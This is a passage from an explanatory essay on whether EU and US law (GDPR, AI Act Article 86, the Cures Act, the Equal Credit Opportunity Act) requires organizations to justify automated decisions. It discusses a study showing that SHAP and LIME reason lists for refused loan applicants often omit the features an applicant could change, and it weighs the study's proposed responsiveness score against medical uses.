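The wording of the main provisions supports Tajouri and colleagues. Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR refer to the "logic involved" and the right to contest a decision, and Article 86 of the AI Act refers to "explanations". None of the three requires an organization to show that its decision was right. However, the contrast between the two laws is less sharp than Tajouri and colleagues suggest, because Article 5 of the GDPR has its own accountability rule, which requires organizations to be able to show that they comply with the regulation's data-protection principles, including fairness. This duty to justify how they handle data may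 not extend to justifying a decision to refuse someone a loan.

A report for the European Parliament, which Tajouri and colleagues discuss, defines accountability more strictly, as having to justify decisions and facing possible sanctions if the justifications are inadequate. If courts read the AI Act this way, it would require more than its wording states.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires an explanation of "the main elements of the decision", which a feature attribution only partly provides. When a lender refuses credit, those elements would plausibly include the cut-off and any employee's judgement, as well as the predicted risk. But the lender could state its cut-off without justifying it.

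### American rules for clinical software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 comes closer to requiring medical reasons. It exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical decision support centers on this condition.

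Suppose a program recommends a vasopressor, citing a treatment guideline and the patient's blood pressure. The doctor can read the guideline, check the measurement and decide whether the recommendation follows. If the program shows only that blood pressure added 8 points to a risk score and lactate added 10, the doctor can check the measurements but not whether they deserve that much weight, or whether the drug helps similar patients. An attribution could be part of the basis for a recommendation, but the doctor would find it hard to review independently without evidence from outside the model.

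Meeting the condition still doesn't guarantee that a recommendation is justified, because a doctor might be able to review one that rests on a poor guideline. If software fails the condition, its maker can seek authorization for it as a medical device. The regulator's evidence that the software is safe and effective could then do more to justify its use than any feature-attribution chart.

Another American rule, issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act, prohibited health organizations that receive federal funds from discriminating through patient-care decision tools. It also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

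The organization can identify such tools from a list of their inputs, without attributions, though attributions might help it decide which tools to examine first. But the software that predicted health costs didn't use race as an input, so a search for tools that did would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied, and enforcing the ban would have required an audit like the one by Obermeyer and colleagues.

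### The reasons in a lender's letter

For about half a century, American lenders have had to give refused applicants reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to list the "principal reasons" for a refusal. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025), many companies now choose these reasons by taking the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores.

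The paper uses an invented dataset to show what can go wrong. A model decides on loans using only whether applicants are at least 60 and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings.

| Age and savings | Didn't repay | Repaid | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, low savings | 40 | 10 | refuse |
| Under 60, high savings | 10 | 30 | approve |
| 60 or over, low savings | 20 | 10 | refuse |
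| 60 or over, high savings | 30 | 10 | refuse |

The model approves 40 of the 160 people, so the baseline is 0.25, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. For a 65-year-old with low savings, the output is 0. Knowing either her age or her savings lowers the average output to 0, so whichever comes first contributes −0.25 and the other contributes nothing. SHAP averages over the two orders and gives each feature −0.125. A letter based on these values would list low savings as a reason, but the model would refuse her however much she saved.

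Cheon and colleagues tested how often this happens with three public credit datasets and three kinds of model. For each refused applicant they listed the four highest-scoring features, since American regulators recommend giving up to four reasons. They then checked whether changing any one of these features, within realistic limits, would reverse the decision. These are the results for logistic regression, a simple and widely used type of model:

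| Dataset | People | Refused applicants who could succeed by changing one feature | SHAP lists that included such a feature | LIME lists that included such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 5,842 | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

In the FICO data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists contained no feature that the applicant could change alone to get the loan. That figure overstates SHAP's failure, because 59% of refused applicants had no such feature to list. Some of them would have had to change several features at once, and 22.2% of all refused applicants couldn't have got the loan through any change. SHAP identified a useful feature for just over half of the applicants who could have got the loan with a single change (22.7% out of 41.0%). In the German data, it did so for none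 of them.

Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, only partly improved the SHAP lists. The share of lists with at least one useful feature rose to 29.7% in the FICO data, 34.9% in the German data and 66.9% in the third dataset.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score instead:

score = feasible changes to the feature that reverse the refusal / all feasible changes to the feature

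In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. He could reduce his loans to two, one or none, and two of these three changes would lead to approval, so the score for loans is 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always work, so its score is 1. He can't change his age, which scores 0. (For features with too many possible values to count, the software estimates the proportion from a random sample.)

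Every feature with a score above zero can reverse the decision, so lists built this way were certain to do perfectly on the paper's main measure. The experiment didn't test whether real applicants understood the lists or got loans afterwards. The score also treats all feasible changes as equally likely, although paying off one loan is easier than paying off three. The basic version doesn't show how large a change the applicant needs. Cheon and colleagues also offer a version that takes the difficulty of changes into account.

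A more serious objection is that recourse is only one purpose of these letters. Cheon and colleagues say they are also meant to expose discrimination and let people correct errors. For one refused applicant in the third dataset, SHAP listed late payments, credit use, age and number of dependants, while the responsiveness list contained only income and the number of credit lines. The responsiveness list was better advice, but it did not show that age had counted against the applicant. If late payments had been recorded by mistake, only the SHAP list would have prompted a correction.

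Cheon and colleagues also suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from applicants whom no change would help, and notify developers or regulators instead. This would avoid giving false hope, but those applicants may have the most reason to contest the model. A better letter could tell applicants that no change they could make would have altered the decision, and still list the factors that counted in it.

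### From credit to medicine

A borrower usually wants the lender's decision to change, and changing the right input achieves that even if it doesn't make him more likely to repay. But a patient usually wants to survive, so a lower predicted risk from the model doesn't help her if her real risk stays the same.

The responsiveness score can therefore be dangerous in a clinic. In the worked example with an alert at 20%, entering "no drug" for the patient on a vasopressor cancels the alert. That is the only possible change to the feature, so the vasopressor gets the maximum score of 1. A doctor who took this as advice might stop a drug that was keeping the patient alive.

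Responsiveness matters more when a model controls access to care. A patient refused a place on a transplant list might want to know that a newer kidney test would make her eligible. But she can't reasonably pursue every change that would raise her priority, because some would require her to become sicker. The other two purposes of lenders' letters apply more easily to patients, who also need to find errors in their records and to learn whether a characteristic such as race counted against them.

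### What compliance shows about justification

When an organization complies with a duty to explain, that is some evidence that people can contest its decisions, but not that the decisions are right. A lender could accurately explain a cut-off that is far too strict, and Dun & Bradstreet's failure to explain CK's score doesn't prove that she could have afforded the contract.

The standards for judging a decision come mostly from other areas of law, such as discrimination law, consumer law and doctors' duty of care to their patients. Suppose that in 2028 a hospital tells a woman that its triage system rated her as low priority, that a nurse agreed, and that the main factors were her normal blood pressure and temperature. This could satisfy Article 86. If she complains that she waited too long, the hospital will need evidence that patients like her can safely wait and a justification for treating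 others first. Article 86 does not expressly require the original explanation to include either.

Courts could narrow that gap. The European consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Court of Justice already interprets the GDPR's right in light of that purpose. If it treats Article 86 the same way, a hospital may have to disclose its cut-off and any rule it used to rank patients, because a patient can't challenge a rule she doesn't know about.
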